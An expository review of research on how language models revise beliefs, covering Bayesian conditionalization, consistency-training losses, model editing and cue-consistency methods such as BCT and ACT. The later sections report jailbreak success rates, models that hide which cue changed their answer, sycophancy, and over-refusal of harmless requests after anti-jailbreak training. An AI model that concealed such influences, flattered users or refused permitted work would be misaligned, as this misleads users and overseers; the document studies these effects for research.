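This test catches the agent that updates in the wrong direction. Its probability for H will be 0.9 only if the trial finds harm, but its present probability for H given that result is 0.368. The inert agent passes again if it is sure that its later probability will be 0.7, because conditioning on something it is already sure of leaves its probability for H at 0.7. To catch this agent, a test has to compare its response to the evidence with the response implied by its own P(E given H) and P(E given not-H).

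Failing the test is not always irrational either. In one of Christensen's examples, someone has taken a drug that in an hour will make them believe they can fly. They expect their confidence to rise, but they should not raise it now. A model would be in much the same position if it could predict that a user's insistence would eventually change its belief.

### Probabilities of 0 and 1

If P(H) is 0, then P(H and E) is also 0, and so is P(H given E). If P(H) is 1, then P(not-H) is 0 and stays at 0, so P(H) stays at 1. Conditionalization can therefore never move an agent away from complete certainty.

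An agent that is nearly certain can still change its mind, but it needs more evidence. If independent trials all find harm, each with the probabilities above, an agent that starts at 0.7 drops below 0.5 after one trial. An agent that starts at 0.99 needs four trials, and one that starts at 0.999999 needs ten. An agent that starts at 1 stays at 1 however many trials find harm.

Some philosophers therefore defend a norm called Regularity, which requires a probability above 0 for every claim that isn't self-contradictory. Conditionalization violates this norm, because an agent that learns E gives E probability 1 and not-E probability 0 from then on. If the researchers later retract the trial's result, the agent can't lower its probability for E. Jeffrey's rule avoids this by allowing P(E) to stay below 1. William Harper and Isaac Levi proposed instead that an agent should revise its certainties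 by principles like the AGM postulates, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

The formula is also undefined when P(E) is 0, because it divides by P(E). An agent can assign probability 0 to E without being dogmatic. For example, if it considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely, it gives probability 0 to the claim that the bias is exactly 0.5. Rescorla's *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* extends the rule and its Dutch book argument to many such cases.

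One way consistency training might impair revision is by pushing a model's probabilities toward 0 or 1, because a ϕ that compares sampled yes-or-no answers rewards certainty. If the model then conditionalized on what it read, its probabilities would hardly change. But a model need not conditionalize. It computes its answer to each prompt separately, so it could always answer "safe" when the trial is not in its prompt and always answer "harmful" when it is. An experiment is needed to find out which of these happens.

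### Weight of evidence

Two agents can hold the same probability and still be right to respond differently to the same evidence. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 5 of 10 tosses and another in 500 of 1,000. For an agent that initially considered every bias equally likely, the probability of heads on the next toss, after h heads in n tosses, is

(h + 1) / (n + 2).

The probability of heads is 0.5 for both coins. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the probability rises to 16/22, or about 0.73, for the first coin but only to 511/1012, or about 0.505, for the second. The second coin's larger record has more weight, meaning that more evidence supports the probability.

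The economist John Maynard Keynes called this the "weight of argument". Others often call it the "weight of evidence", but Peden (2018) warns that this phrase can also mean how strongly the evidence confirms a hypothesis or, in law, which side it favours.

A stated probability does not show how much evidence it rests on, so a small change of mind is not by itself a sign of stubbornness. A model that has read thousands of documents supporting a claim has reason to resist a single document against it. Training that only rewards agreement between a model's answers adds no new evidence about the world. It may help the model combine things it already knew, which could justify some extra resistance to new evidence. If the model resisted more than that, it would be treating its evidence as stronger than it is, as if it had seen 1,000 coin tosses instead of 10.

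At the extreme, an agent might consider every possible sequence of heads and tails equally likely. This amounts to certainty that the coin is fair, so even after a million heads in a row, the agent would still assign heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss. It is coherent and conditionalizes, but never learns from the tosses. Coherence over time ensures that an agent responds to what it regards as evidence, but the agent may regard very little as evidence.

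### Consistency relations that include evidence

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured consistency in a way that includes evidence. In one of their examples, the model reads that a speaker prefers "social observers", and the rival claims are that the speaker's favourite author is Shakespeare or Jane Austen. For a piece of evidence x and rival claims c₁ and c₂, they compared

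expected update = log [P(x given c₁) / P(x given c₂)],
observed update = log [P(c₁ given x) / P(c₂ given x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)],

taking every probability from the model itself. With natural logarithms, the expected update in the MSG example is log(0.2 / 0.8) ≈ −1.39. The agent that conditionalizes makes exactly this update, while the agent that stays at 0.7 makes an update of 0.

The correlation between expected and observed updates was higher in larger models, but a correlation can be perfect even if a model always moves only a tenth as far as it should. The slope measures stubbornness better. It was below 1 in every model, ranging from about 0.30 to 0.48 in the ten for which the study lists figures. At a slope of 0.4, an agent in the MSG example would stop at about 0.57 instead of 0.37.

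The models had up to about 15 billion parameters and had not been fine-tuned. Imran and colleagues could not explain the shortfall, but it was larger when the model assigned a low probability to the text of the evidence. The shortfall may therefore reflect token probabilities as much as a tendency to keep existing beliefs.

The same comparison could serve as a training objective. Suppose ϕ covers four prompts, which ask for P(H), P(E given H), P(E given not-H), and the probability of H once the trial result is in the prompt. The answers 0.7, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.37 satisfy Bayes' theorem and score 0. If the last answer stays at 0.7, the set violates the theorem and scores −1, so failing to update is an inconsistency under this relation. If ϕ compares only P(H) and P(not-H) without the trial, the agent that updates and the one that doesn't both answer 0.7 and 0.3 and score 0. Training on that relation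 rewards neither following the evidence nor ignoring it, so any effect on revision would be a side effect.

Including the evidence still does not guarantee good revision. The stubborn model could also reach a score of 0 by changing its second and third answers to 0.5, implying that the trial has no bearing on whether MSG is safe. To prevent this, trainers would also have to reward accurate answers about what the evidence shows.

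## Training models not to contradict themselves, and what it does to new facts

Most researchers who train models not to contradict themselves use simpler relations than Bayes' theorem, such as transitivity and negation, and leave out evidence. Every such method needs a way to decide which of two conflicting answers to change. The same problem comes up when a model learns a new fact that conflicts with its old answers.

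### Turning a rule into a loss

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) developed an early general method in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*. They used BERT, a small language model, to classify whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Its labels should follow the rule that if P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z. For example, "John is on a train to Berlin" entails that John is travelling there, which contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin", so the first sentence contradicts the last. One BERT classifier scored about 90% on a standard test, but in about 46% of the cases where its labels satisfied both premises of the rule, it did not label P and Z as contradictory.

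To turn the rule into a loss, Li and colleagues put probabilities in place of verdicts. "And" becomes multiplication, and "a implies b" becomes b/a, capped at 1. The negative logarithm of the result is

loss = max(0, ln e(P,H) + ln c(H,Z) − ln c(P,Z)),

where e is the classifier's probability for entailment and c its probability for contradiction. If the premises have probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 and the conclusion has 0.5, the loss is ln(0.72 / 0.5), or about 0.36.

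Training can remove this loss by raising the conclusion to 0.72, lowering the first premise to 0.625, or lowering the second to about 0.56. The formula does not determine which repair is correct, just as consistency alone did not determine which belief to give up after the black swan. But a classifier computes its probabilities from raw scores, and the loss pushes each score with a strength of 1 minus the probability, which is 0.1 and 0.2 for the premises and 0.5 for the conclusion. The least certain answer therefore moves most. This amounts to an entrenchment order based on confidence, which works well only if the confident answers are correct.

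In practice, all the answers depend on the same weights, so the outcome can be different. Li and colleagues trained on labelled examples and 100,000 unlabelled triples of image captions. They also added a similar loss for symmetry, which requires H to contradict P whenever P contradicts H. The share of test triples that broke a transitivity rule fell from 4.5% to 0.6%. Accuracy hardly changed, from 90.3% to 90.2% on one labelled test and from 84.0% to 84.2% on another.

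Violations of the rule in the Berlin example fell from 1.8% of triples to 0.2%, almost entirely because the trained classifier accepted fewer premises. When it did accept both premises, it still missed the conclusion 46.5% of the time, compared with 49.6% before training. Out of 100,000 caption pairs, the number it called contradictory fell from 18,679 to 4,685, and the number it called neutral rose from 60,473 to 83,670. Li and colleagues had drawn the captions at random within a topic, so "neutral" was probably correct for many of these pairs. However, they report that without any labelled examples the losses can push every verdict to neutral, which satisfies the rule because the classifier never accepts a premise.

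### A reward for certainty

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, extended this kind of training to larger models and to any rule of propositional logic. They ask the model about each fact, read off the probability that it answers "true", and add up the probabilities of all the combinations of answers that the rule allows. The negative logarithm of that sum is known as the semantic loss. One of their rules is that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. Let a and b be the model's probabilities for the two claims. The rule forbids only the combination "true, false", so

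loss = −ln(1 − a(1 − b)).

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, this is about 0.60.

For negation, a and b are the probabilities of a claim and its negation, and the loss is −ln(a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b). A model that assigns them 0.7 and 0.3 is perfectly coherent, but its loss is about 0.54. The formula rewards certainty because it treats the two answers as independent, and a ϕ that compares sampled answers also rewards certainty. Li and colleagues' loss for a single implication, ln(a/b), does not reward certainty, because it is 0 whenever the conclusion's probability b is at least as high as the premise's probability a.

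Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence can bias what the model learns. They measured consistency, factual accuracy and fluency, but did not test whether any added certainty made the trained models less responsive to counterevidence.

### Which answer gives way

An older approach left the model unchanged and repaired its answers afterwards. BeliefBank, introduced by Nora Kassner and colleagues in 2021, stored a model's answers about animals and plants in a separate memory. A solver then looked for the set of changes that would remove the contradictions with the lowest total penalty, where flipping a confident answer carried a higher penalty than flipping a doubtful one. Here too, confidence served as the entrenchment order. Calanzone and colleagues point out that such a solver can guarantee consistency only among the facts it handles in one call. It also has to run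 every time someone uses the model.

Calanzone and colleagues used BeliefBank's facts and rules as training data instead. They also changed the implication rule so that the model could not satisfy it by denying a true premise. If the database records the premise as true, only "true, true" counts, and the loss becomes −ln(ab), where a and b are the model's probabilities that the premise and conclusion are true. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the loss is about 0.80. Lowering a now increases the loss, so the database determines which answer the model has to change.

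They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the negation rule, on this implication rule, and on both together. In the table below, factual accuracy is an F1 score, which penalizes both rejecting true statements and accepting false ones. The next two columns give the share of cases in which the model's own answers satisfied each rule. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

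| Training | Factual accuracy | Implication | Negation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 52.3 |
| Negation rule | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 62.2 |
| Implication rule | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 67.2 |
| Both rules | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 62.2 |

Training on implications alone made the model almost perfect at implications, but it gave the same verdict to a claim and its negation 99% of the time. Training on negation alone had the opposite effect, lowering implication consistency from 0.45 to 0.14. Removing one kind of contradiction can therefore create another, so developers have to train on every relation they care about. Training on both rules gave the best average, but with somewhat lower factual accuracy than training on the implication rule. Perplexity rose from 52.3 to 62.2, which suggests a modest loss of fluency, although Calanzone and colleagues conclude that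 their method does not harm it. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of facts raised perplexity to 116.9.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, settle the conflicts in the training data. They study models that compare two items, such as two summaries of the same text, and measure three properties:

- Transitivity: the share of randomly drawn sets of items whose comparisons contain no cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.
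- Commutativity: the share of pairs for which the verdict stays the same when the items swap places in the prompt.
- Negation invariance: the share of comparisons for which the model reverses its verdict when it gets the opposite question, such as which summary is worse.

With sets of five items, a judge that chose at random in each of the ten pairs would score about 12% on transitivity, because only 120 of the 1,024 possible patterns contain no cycles.

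The REPAIR method turns human comparisons into a ranking, then trains the model on the comparisons that the ranking implies. An item's score is its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and also prefer A to D and D to C. Then A scores 1/3, B and D score 0, and C scores −1/3. A ranks above C, so REPAIR reverses the human verdict that C beats A. Which verdict is reversed depends on the other comparisons, not on the model's confidence.

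Liu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B, using human comparisons of summaries. They flipped 10% of the labels to simulate noise. Ordinary fine-tuning on the noisy labels raised transitivity from 81.1% to 91.9% and agreement with human judges from 64.3% to 70.3%. REPAIR brought transitivity to 95.4% and left human agreement at 70.1%. Negation invariance improved only when the training data also contained the opposite questions, rising from 60.8% to 87.9%, while human agreement fell to 69.7%. That is 0.6 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, a difference too small to mean much on a test sample of 200 instances.

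These gains are in how well a model ranks summaries, so we can infer little from them about how it would respond to evidence. Models with more transitive judgements also agreed more often with their own repeated samples, which hints at a link to belief revision. But this correlation does not establish that training for transitivity makes answers harder to change.

### A new fact on its own

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, measured how far a new fact spreads to related answers when a model trains on that fact alone. They trained an 83-million-parameter model from scratch on sentences about a hypothetical world based on the Wikidata database. In this world, some facts make others more likely; for example, where people studied affects their likely occupation. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences to calculate the correct probabilities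 after any change.

They then fine-tuned the language model on one changed fact at a time. In one case it learned that Grace Stone Coates had studied at San Salvador University. This should have changed her most likely occupation in this world from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make the inference. It did not even come to accept the sentence stating that the new fact "is true". The model learned the new fact in every test case, but where that fact should have changed the answer to a second question, accuracy on the second question fell from 97% before the edit to 1% after it, because the model's answer did not change to match.

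This model had no consistency training, so a model can fail to revise related beliefs without such training. The model was also very small and had not learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean. Hase and colleagues allow that a larger one might do better.

### Training on the consequences as well

A natural remedy is to train on the new fact's consequences too. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, have the model work these out for itself. The procedure starts from a seed sentence and has four steps:

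1. The model generates sentences that the seed implies and sentences that contradict it.
2. Optionally, the model checks each of these relations again, and the procedure drops the doubtful ones.
3. The model gives each sentence a probability of being true. The procedure then picks the most probable assignment of "true" and "false" that respects all the implications and contradictions.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the sentences that came out true.

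For example, a model might give the seed "Country music originated in the United Kingdom" a probability of 0.1, the implied sentence that the UK is famous for country music 0.2, and the contradictory sentence that country music comes from the United States 0.9 (these numbers are invented). If the seed is true, the implied sentence must be true and the contradictory one false, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002. If the seed is false, the most probable combination is that the implied sentence is also false and the contradictory one is true, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648. The procedure therefore rejects the seed and trains the model on the contradictory sentence.

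When researchers use the method to teach a model a new fact, they fix the seed as true and train the model on the seed and its implications, even if the model assigns them a low probability. This builds AGM's Success postulate into the training. The same procedure can therefore reinforce the model's existing view or overturn it, depending on whether researchers fix the seed as true.

Without a trusted source, the method can help only if the model is already mostly right. Akyürek and colleagues prove a simplified version of this. If the model answers the seed questions correctly with probability at least p, then for the method to help, a correct seed answer must on average raise the chance of answering a related question correctly by a factor of at least 1/p. If the seed answers are right 80% of the time, that factor must be at least 1.25.

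With ordinary prompting, Llama-2-7B was 71.7% accurate on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things. Its accuracy rose to 83.5% after it trained only on sentences it had generated and checked itself. Without the consistency check in the method's third step, accuracy reached 77.5%, so removing contradictions seems to have helped.

The gain in consistency is smaller than it first appears. CREAK includes 250 pairs of similar claims with opposite truth values, such as that the actor Zendaya grew up in the US and that she grew up in Scotland. The share of pairs in which the model called both claims true fell from 34.4% to 19.2%. But calling both false is also inconsistent when one of them must be true. A model that gives both claims the same label gets exactly one of them right, so the published averages imply how often it called both false. That share rose from 18.4%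 to 27.6%, so the share of pairs with the same label fell only from 52.8% to 46.8%. As with Li and colleagues' classifier, part of the improvement came from calling fewer claims true.

The results for new facts are stronger. The MQuAKE benchmark tests whether a model can combine newly learned facts with other knowledge. For instance, a model that learns that Rishi Sunak has replaced Boris Johnson as British prime minister should also change its answer about who the prime minister's wife is. After ten new facts, fine-tuning on the facts alone gave 0.7% accuracy on such questions, while training on their implications as well gave 20.0%. The best version, in which the model first recalled related background knowledge and then drew conclusions from the combination, reached 41.7%. The advantage was smaller with 1,000 facts, where the best version reached 15.4%, compared with 4.1% for ordinary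 fine-tuning and 11.4% for a system that stored the facts outside the model.

The method also reduced the Reversal Curse, a common failure in which a model that has learned "A is B" can't answer questions that start from B. When the training data named the parents of celebrities, the model could name the child of a given parent in only 2.2% of cases after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 48.3% after deductive closure training. Its accuracy at naming a celebrity's parent fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. The gains were smaller for names and descriptions, where reversed accuracy rose from 3.7% to 10.7% in one direction and from 3.0% to 15.7% in the other.

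This is good evidence that consistency training can help a model revise related beliefs, as long as the relations used in training include the new fact. The model no longer just repeats the new fact while keeping its old answers. But the training doesn't teach the model to judge whether it should believe the new fact, because the researchers have already decided that it should.

### What should follow from a new fact

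Deductive closure training uses the model itself to determine what a new fact implies. Hase and colleagues describe twelve open problems with editing a model's beliefs, several of which concern this step. For example, if a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. There is no agreed way to determine which is most plausible, so there is no agreed answer to what the edited model should give as Obama's nationality. AGM leaves this choice to the entrenchment order.

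Many consequences are also only probable. On learning that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate, a model should change its probability that the animal is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much. The basic version of deductive closure training handles this badly because it labels each generated sentence true or false, which turns a likely consequence into a certain one. Akyürek and colleagues suggest a version that would keep the probabilities, but they did not test it.

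What a model should conclude after an edit also depends on its other beliefs, so a surprising answer may reflect unusual prior beliefs rather than a faulty revision. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked for this.

The philosopher Gregor Betz and the computer scientist Kyle Richardson made the problem manageable by using artificial languages, in which researchers know every correct inference. In a 2022 study, they proposed an explanation for why models contradict themselves. Suppose three authors each hold consistent views. The first believes p, "if p then q" and q. The second believes p but rejects both the conditional and q. The third rejects p and q but accepts the conditional. Two of the three accept p, two accept the conditional, and two reject q, so the majority views contradict each other. A model that learns each sentence according to how often authors assert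 it will inherit that contradiction.

As a remedy, Betz and Richardson used a form of self-training modelled on what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting particular judgements and general principles until they fit together. The model trained on texts it generated from its current beliefs, which reduced the contradictions and let it settle on a new set of beliefs.

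In a 2023 study, Betz and Richardson found that self-training, in which a model trains on its own output, made models' beliefs more coherent and also helped the models revise them. The models held degrees of belief about a few objects arranged in an order. Self-training brought these degrees of belief closer to the probability axioms and to the logic of the ordering. After the models had taken in a new piece of evidence, further self-training spread the effects of that evidence to their other beliefs.

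The setting was very simple, however. Hase and colleagues also note that Betz and Richardson compared a model's new probabilities with its own earlier ones, whereas Hase and colleagues' test used an ideal Bayesian reasoner as the standard. A model that badly misjudged what the evidence means could still do well when compared with its own earlier probabilities.

### Whether the model can change its mind again

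A fact that a model has learned may later turn out to be wrong, so it matters how firmly training fixes it. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined this on a larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B. They chose 100 facts that the model mostly got wrong and taught it the correct answers in different ways, including training on paraphrases of each fact and training on questions and answers drawn from supporting material.

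The paper's own method, structure-aware training, starts by making two copies of the model trained on paraphrases. One copy stays frozen and answers each question without added context. The other gets the same question after a passage of related facts or general background text, and learns to match the frozen copy's answer probabilities. This trains the model to give the same answer whatever passage precedes the question.

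The model answered 92.4% of the questions correctly after training on paraphrases and 93.0% after structure-aware training. Xu and colleagues then added misleading text to the prompt, which gave a wrong answer or discussed the wrong person or thing. In some tests the text came from other AI agents, and in others it came from documents, including ones presented as academic papers or news reports. Average accuracy fell to 30.9% for the model trained on paraphrases but only to 60.6% for the one with structure-aware training. Structure-aware training gave slightly lower accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU, at 80.1% instead of 82.9%.

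The training passages contained related facts or background text, yet the model also became more resistant to passages that favoured a different answer. This resistance is useful when those passages are wrong, as they all were in this experiment. But some were made by taking a true statement about the subject and substituting the wrong name, and a genuine correction from a journal could look much the same in the prompt. The training made the model less likely to accept false passages. It may also have made the model less likely to accept true corrections, but the experiment included none, so it can't show whether this happened. Xu and colleagues warn that people could misuse the method to reinforce errors "against corrective external evidence".

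They also found a link between coherence and resistance to misleading text in models they had not trained. They selected facts that a model answered correctly in all 30 samples, and scored each fact by how reliably the model also answered related questions. After Qwen3-30B was shown one misleading peer discussion, its accuracy fell to 82.4% on roughly the highest-scoring third of these facts and to 70.8% on the lowest-scoring third. One explanation is that coherent beliefs are harder to dislodge. Another is that the model had read more about the high-scoring facts, and resisted more because it had more evidence for them. Since all the added text was misleading, the result does not distinguish justified firmness from stubbornness.

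### Facts in the weights and evidence in conversation

Most of these experiments put new facts into the model's weights, so the model can't weigh a claim and reject it, as it could in conversation. A model could therefore update related beliefs well when a fact is trained in, yet still dismiss a sound document in its prompt or accept every document it reads.

Hase and colleagues give a further reason to distinguish the two cases. Pre-training text and human feedback labels are both fixed, so training on them doesn't require a model to take in new information over time. Fine-tuning on a new sentence continues the same training, and there is no particular reason to expect it to engage any ability the model has to revise its beliefs. They also mention evidence, though, that models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning from sources that have proved reliable, which would be a rudimentary form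 of such an ability.

In the part of MQuAKE that Akyürek and colleagues used, the new facts are counterfactual, so success means replacing a true belief with a false one. Hase and colleagues cite earlier work that found it easier to insert falsehoods into a model than to correct its mistakes. The MQuAKE results may therefore overstate how well the method would correct a real error.

Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as its context grows, which is closer to what happens in conversation. To keep problem-solving ability from distorting the result, they used multiple-choice questions in which every option counts as correct. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further pre-training on code and mathematics improved belief consistency, but the same models also made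 more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that belief consistency and superficial consistency are not necessarily linked. Fewer visible contradictions are therefore weak evidence that a model's beliefs develop sensibly as it reads.

Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, in *ReviseQA*, treat it as an open question whether models can revise their beliefs consistently as information is added or withdrawn over several turns of a conversation. To find out how consistency training affects this, researchers could test a model before and after the training, with both sound and unsound counterevidence in its prompt. If the training has mainly made the model more certain, the model should need stronger evidence to change its first answer. If the training has mainly connected the model's answers to each other, the first answer should change about as easily as before, and more of the related answers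 should change with it.

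## Training models to ignore irrelevant cues

Training against contradictions compares a model's answers to different claims. Other methods compare its answers to the same question with and without a cue such as "I believe the answer is B". They train the model to respond the same way in both cases, using its own behaviour without the cue as the target, so they need no labelled answers. However, the model may learn to ignore corrections as well as hints.

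### Four methods

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on the text that the model writes. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, developed it because models often write reasoning that leads to the answer a prompt hints at, without mentioning the hint. It has three steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a cue, and the researchers keep its reasoning and answer, y.
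2. They add a cue that points to one of the options, chosen at random.
3. They fine-tune the model to produce y when it reads the cued prompt, by minimising −log P(y given the cued prompt).

If the cues always pointed to wrong options, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests. Choosing the suggested option at random prevents this, so that the model's reasoning becomes unrelated to the cue.

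Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal state. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token it reads, and every layer of the network adds to that list. These lists are called residual activations. ACT minimises the average, over layers and tokens, of

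‖h(cued prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²,

where h is the activation in the model being trained and h₀ the activation in the original model. The average includes only the tokens that the two prompts share after the cue. It therefore covers the whole question if the cue comes first, but very little if the cue comes last. In a preliminary test, Irpan and colleagues copied the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, while it read prompts with wrong suggestions. The share of suggestions it resisted rose from 49% to 86%. ACT trains a model to produce such activations by itself.

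*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* introduces attention consistency training (AttCT), which trains a model to have similar attention patterns with and without the cue. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes weights that determine how much information a token takes from every earlier token. A token's weights in each head add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. AttCT penalises the difference between each head's distributions with and without the cue, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence.

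Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) looks only at how often the model chooses the cued option. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, sample many answers to both prompts and use reinforcement learning. Let p be the rate at which the model picks the cued option when it sees the cue, and q the rate when it doesn't. Each answer to the cued prompt earns

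reward = −(p − q)(T − p),

where T is 1 if the answer is the cued option and 0 otherwise. If p is 40% and q is 5%, an answer that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other answer earns −0.35 × (−0.4) = 0.14. Training makes the cued option less common until the rates match, at which point every reward is 0. The reward ignores the reasoning, so the model can still mention the cue.

### Benefits and side effects

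Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore one kind of cue, an answer suggested by the user. They then measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when a cue pointed to it. For suggested answers, this excess fell from 23 to 3 percentage points on new sets of questions. Across eight other kinds of cue, the average fell from 43 to 27 points. Training on the model's own answers without any cues lowered the excess for suggested answers only to 16 points.

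One of those eight was the question "Are you sure?", which pressures the model without hinting at an answer. It made the original model abandon 50% of its correct answers and the trained model 17%. But the test started only from correct answers, so it can't show whether the trained model also became less likely to correct a wrong one.

Irpan and colleagues applied BCT and ACT to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model from Google. It already resisted 86.0% of wrong suggestions, so there was little room to improve. BCT raised this to 89.2% and ACT to 86.7%, while accuracy without cues fell from 90.3% to 89.1% with BCT and 87.8% with ACT. The open model Gemma 3 27B improved more, from resisting 67.8% of wrong suggestions to 79.5% with BCT and 80.1% with ACT, and its accuracy rose slightly.

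In the same study, Irpan and colleagues also trained models to ignore jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text designed to get past a model's refusals. On one test set, BCT cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model also began to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, and the share it answered on one set of these fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. The researchers expect that adding suitable examples to the training data would solve this, but they warn that models trained to ignore irrelevant information may end up ignoring too much. The methods also depend on the model behaving well without the cue. In 2026 tests by David Africa and Arathi Mani, BCT and ACT made models that were already sycophantic even more likely to agree with users to please them.

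*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* reports much larger effects for AttCT, which left only 1.9% of the cues' original influence on new questions across five open models, compared with 4% for ACT and 78% for BCT. However, on a separate sycophancy test written by Anthropic, where a model with no sycophancy would side with the user 50% of the time, the models did so 90% of the time before training and still 78–84% of the time after any of the three methods.

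The paper also used BCT to train Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. The training worked, but the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%. The model seems to have learned to stay engaged under pressure, even when it should have stopped in response to a dangerous request.

Imran and colleagues compared RMCT with BCT on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. BCT was more effective against the kind of cue used in training. On five other kinds, the two methods did equally well with Llama, but only RMCT reduced the cues' average influence on GPT OSS. BCT also made both models less likely to mention a cue that had changed their answer, which would make the influence harder for a reader to detect. RMCT largely avoided this. It needed only 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but sampled 256 answers to each.

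### A comparison that included correct cues

These evaluations counted how often models followed cues to wrong answers, so a model that judged cues well could get the same score as one that ignored them all. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with all four methods on the same data to distinguish between these two outcomes.

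The data consisted of 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each with a suggested answer placed before the question. The suggestion was right in 239 cases. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. For the main tests, the researchers took 400 new questions and added cues in six wordings and at four positions, some naming the correct answer and some a wrong one. They measured two rates:

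- Harmful-cue following is the share of questions the model gets right on its own for which a wrong cue makes it choose the cued option. This is a yielding rate.
- Helpful-cue following is the share of questions the model gets wrong on its own for which a correct cue makes it answer correctly. This resembles an updating rate, but it isn't one, because the cue provides no evidence.

The researchers recorded their predictions before each experiment in an append-only file, although nobody outside the team can certify the dates. Of the 27 outcomes they scored, 14 matched the predictions. They also found that inferring a model's answer from its first token could be misleading. For Llama after BCT, an early version of this method disagreed with the written answer on 19.7% of prompts and made the training look harmful where it wasn't.

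All four methods reduced the effect of the trained cue. In a separate test with written answers, the rate at which Gemma followed harmful cues fell from 49% to between 9% and 26%, depending on the method, and Llama's rate fell from 56% to between 4% and 35%. These reductions carried over less well to other kinds of cue. The AttCT paper reports near-zero figures, but for new questions with familiar cue wordings, so they don't contradict this weaker transfer.

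The table shows how much each kind of cue following fell in the main tests, averaged over all cue positions. The ratio is the fall for correct cues divided by the fall for wrong ones. The last two columns show the share of harmful-cue following that each method removed when the cue came at the start of the prompt, as in training, and when it came at the end.

| Model and method | Fall for wrong cues (points) | Fall for correct cues (points) | Ratio | Removed, cue first | Removed, cue last |
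|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 30.4 | 38.4 | 1.26 | 95% | 18% |
| Gemma, ACT | 25.2 | 30.9 | 1.23 | 92% | 9% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 21.2 | 28.0 | 1.32 | 91% | 3% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 37.7 | 41.6 | 1.10 | 92% | 38% |
| Llama, BCT | 4.1 | 14.6 | 3.55 | 72% | −21% |
| Llama, ACT | 18.6 | 24.7 | 1.33 | 93% | 7% |
| Llama, AttCT | 17.1 | 23.2 | 1.36 | 92% | 5% |
| Llama, RMCT | 38.0 | 47.3 | 1.24 | 97% | 62% |

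### Why correct cues lost their effect

Gupta and colleagues count a method as selective if it reduces helpful-cue following at most half as much as harmful-cue following. No method came close, and most reduced helpful-cue following 1.1 to 1.4 times as much. The ratio was unusually high for Llama with BCT, mainly because BCT barely reduced harmful-cue following in that model.

These ratios slightly exaggerate the loss, because the original models followed correct cues more often than wrong ones, so the rate for correct cues could fall further. Relative to their starting rates, both kinds of cue lost about the same share of their influence, again except for Llama with BCT. The ratios also compare different questions, since one rate covers questions the model first answered correctly and the other covers questions it first answered wrongly.

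A further test removed this problem. On questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, the researchers compared a cue naming the correct answer with a cue naming another wrong option. Before ACT, Llama followed the correct cue 66% of the time and the wrong one 57% of the time. Afterwards, it followed them 18% and 15%. The other methods gave similar results, and the drops for the two cues never differed by more than 7 percentage points.

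The same figures show that the original models hardly distinguished correct hints from wrong ones on these questions. They accepted most hints before the training and rejected most of them afterward, so the training did not destroy a well-developed ability to judge hints.

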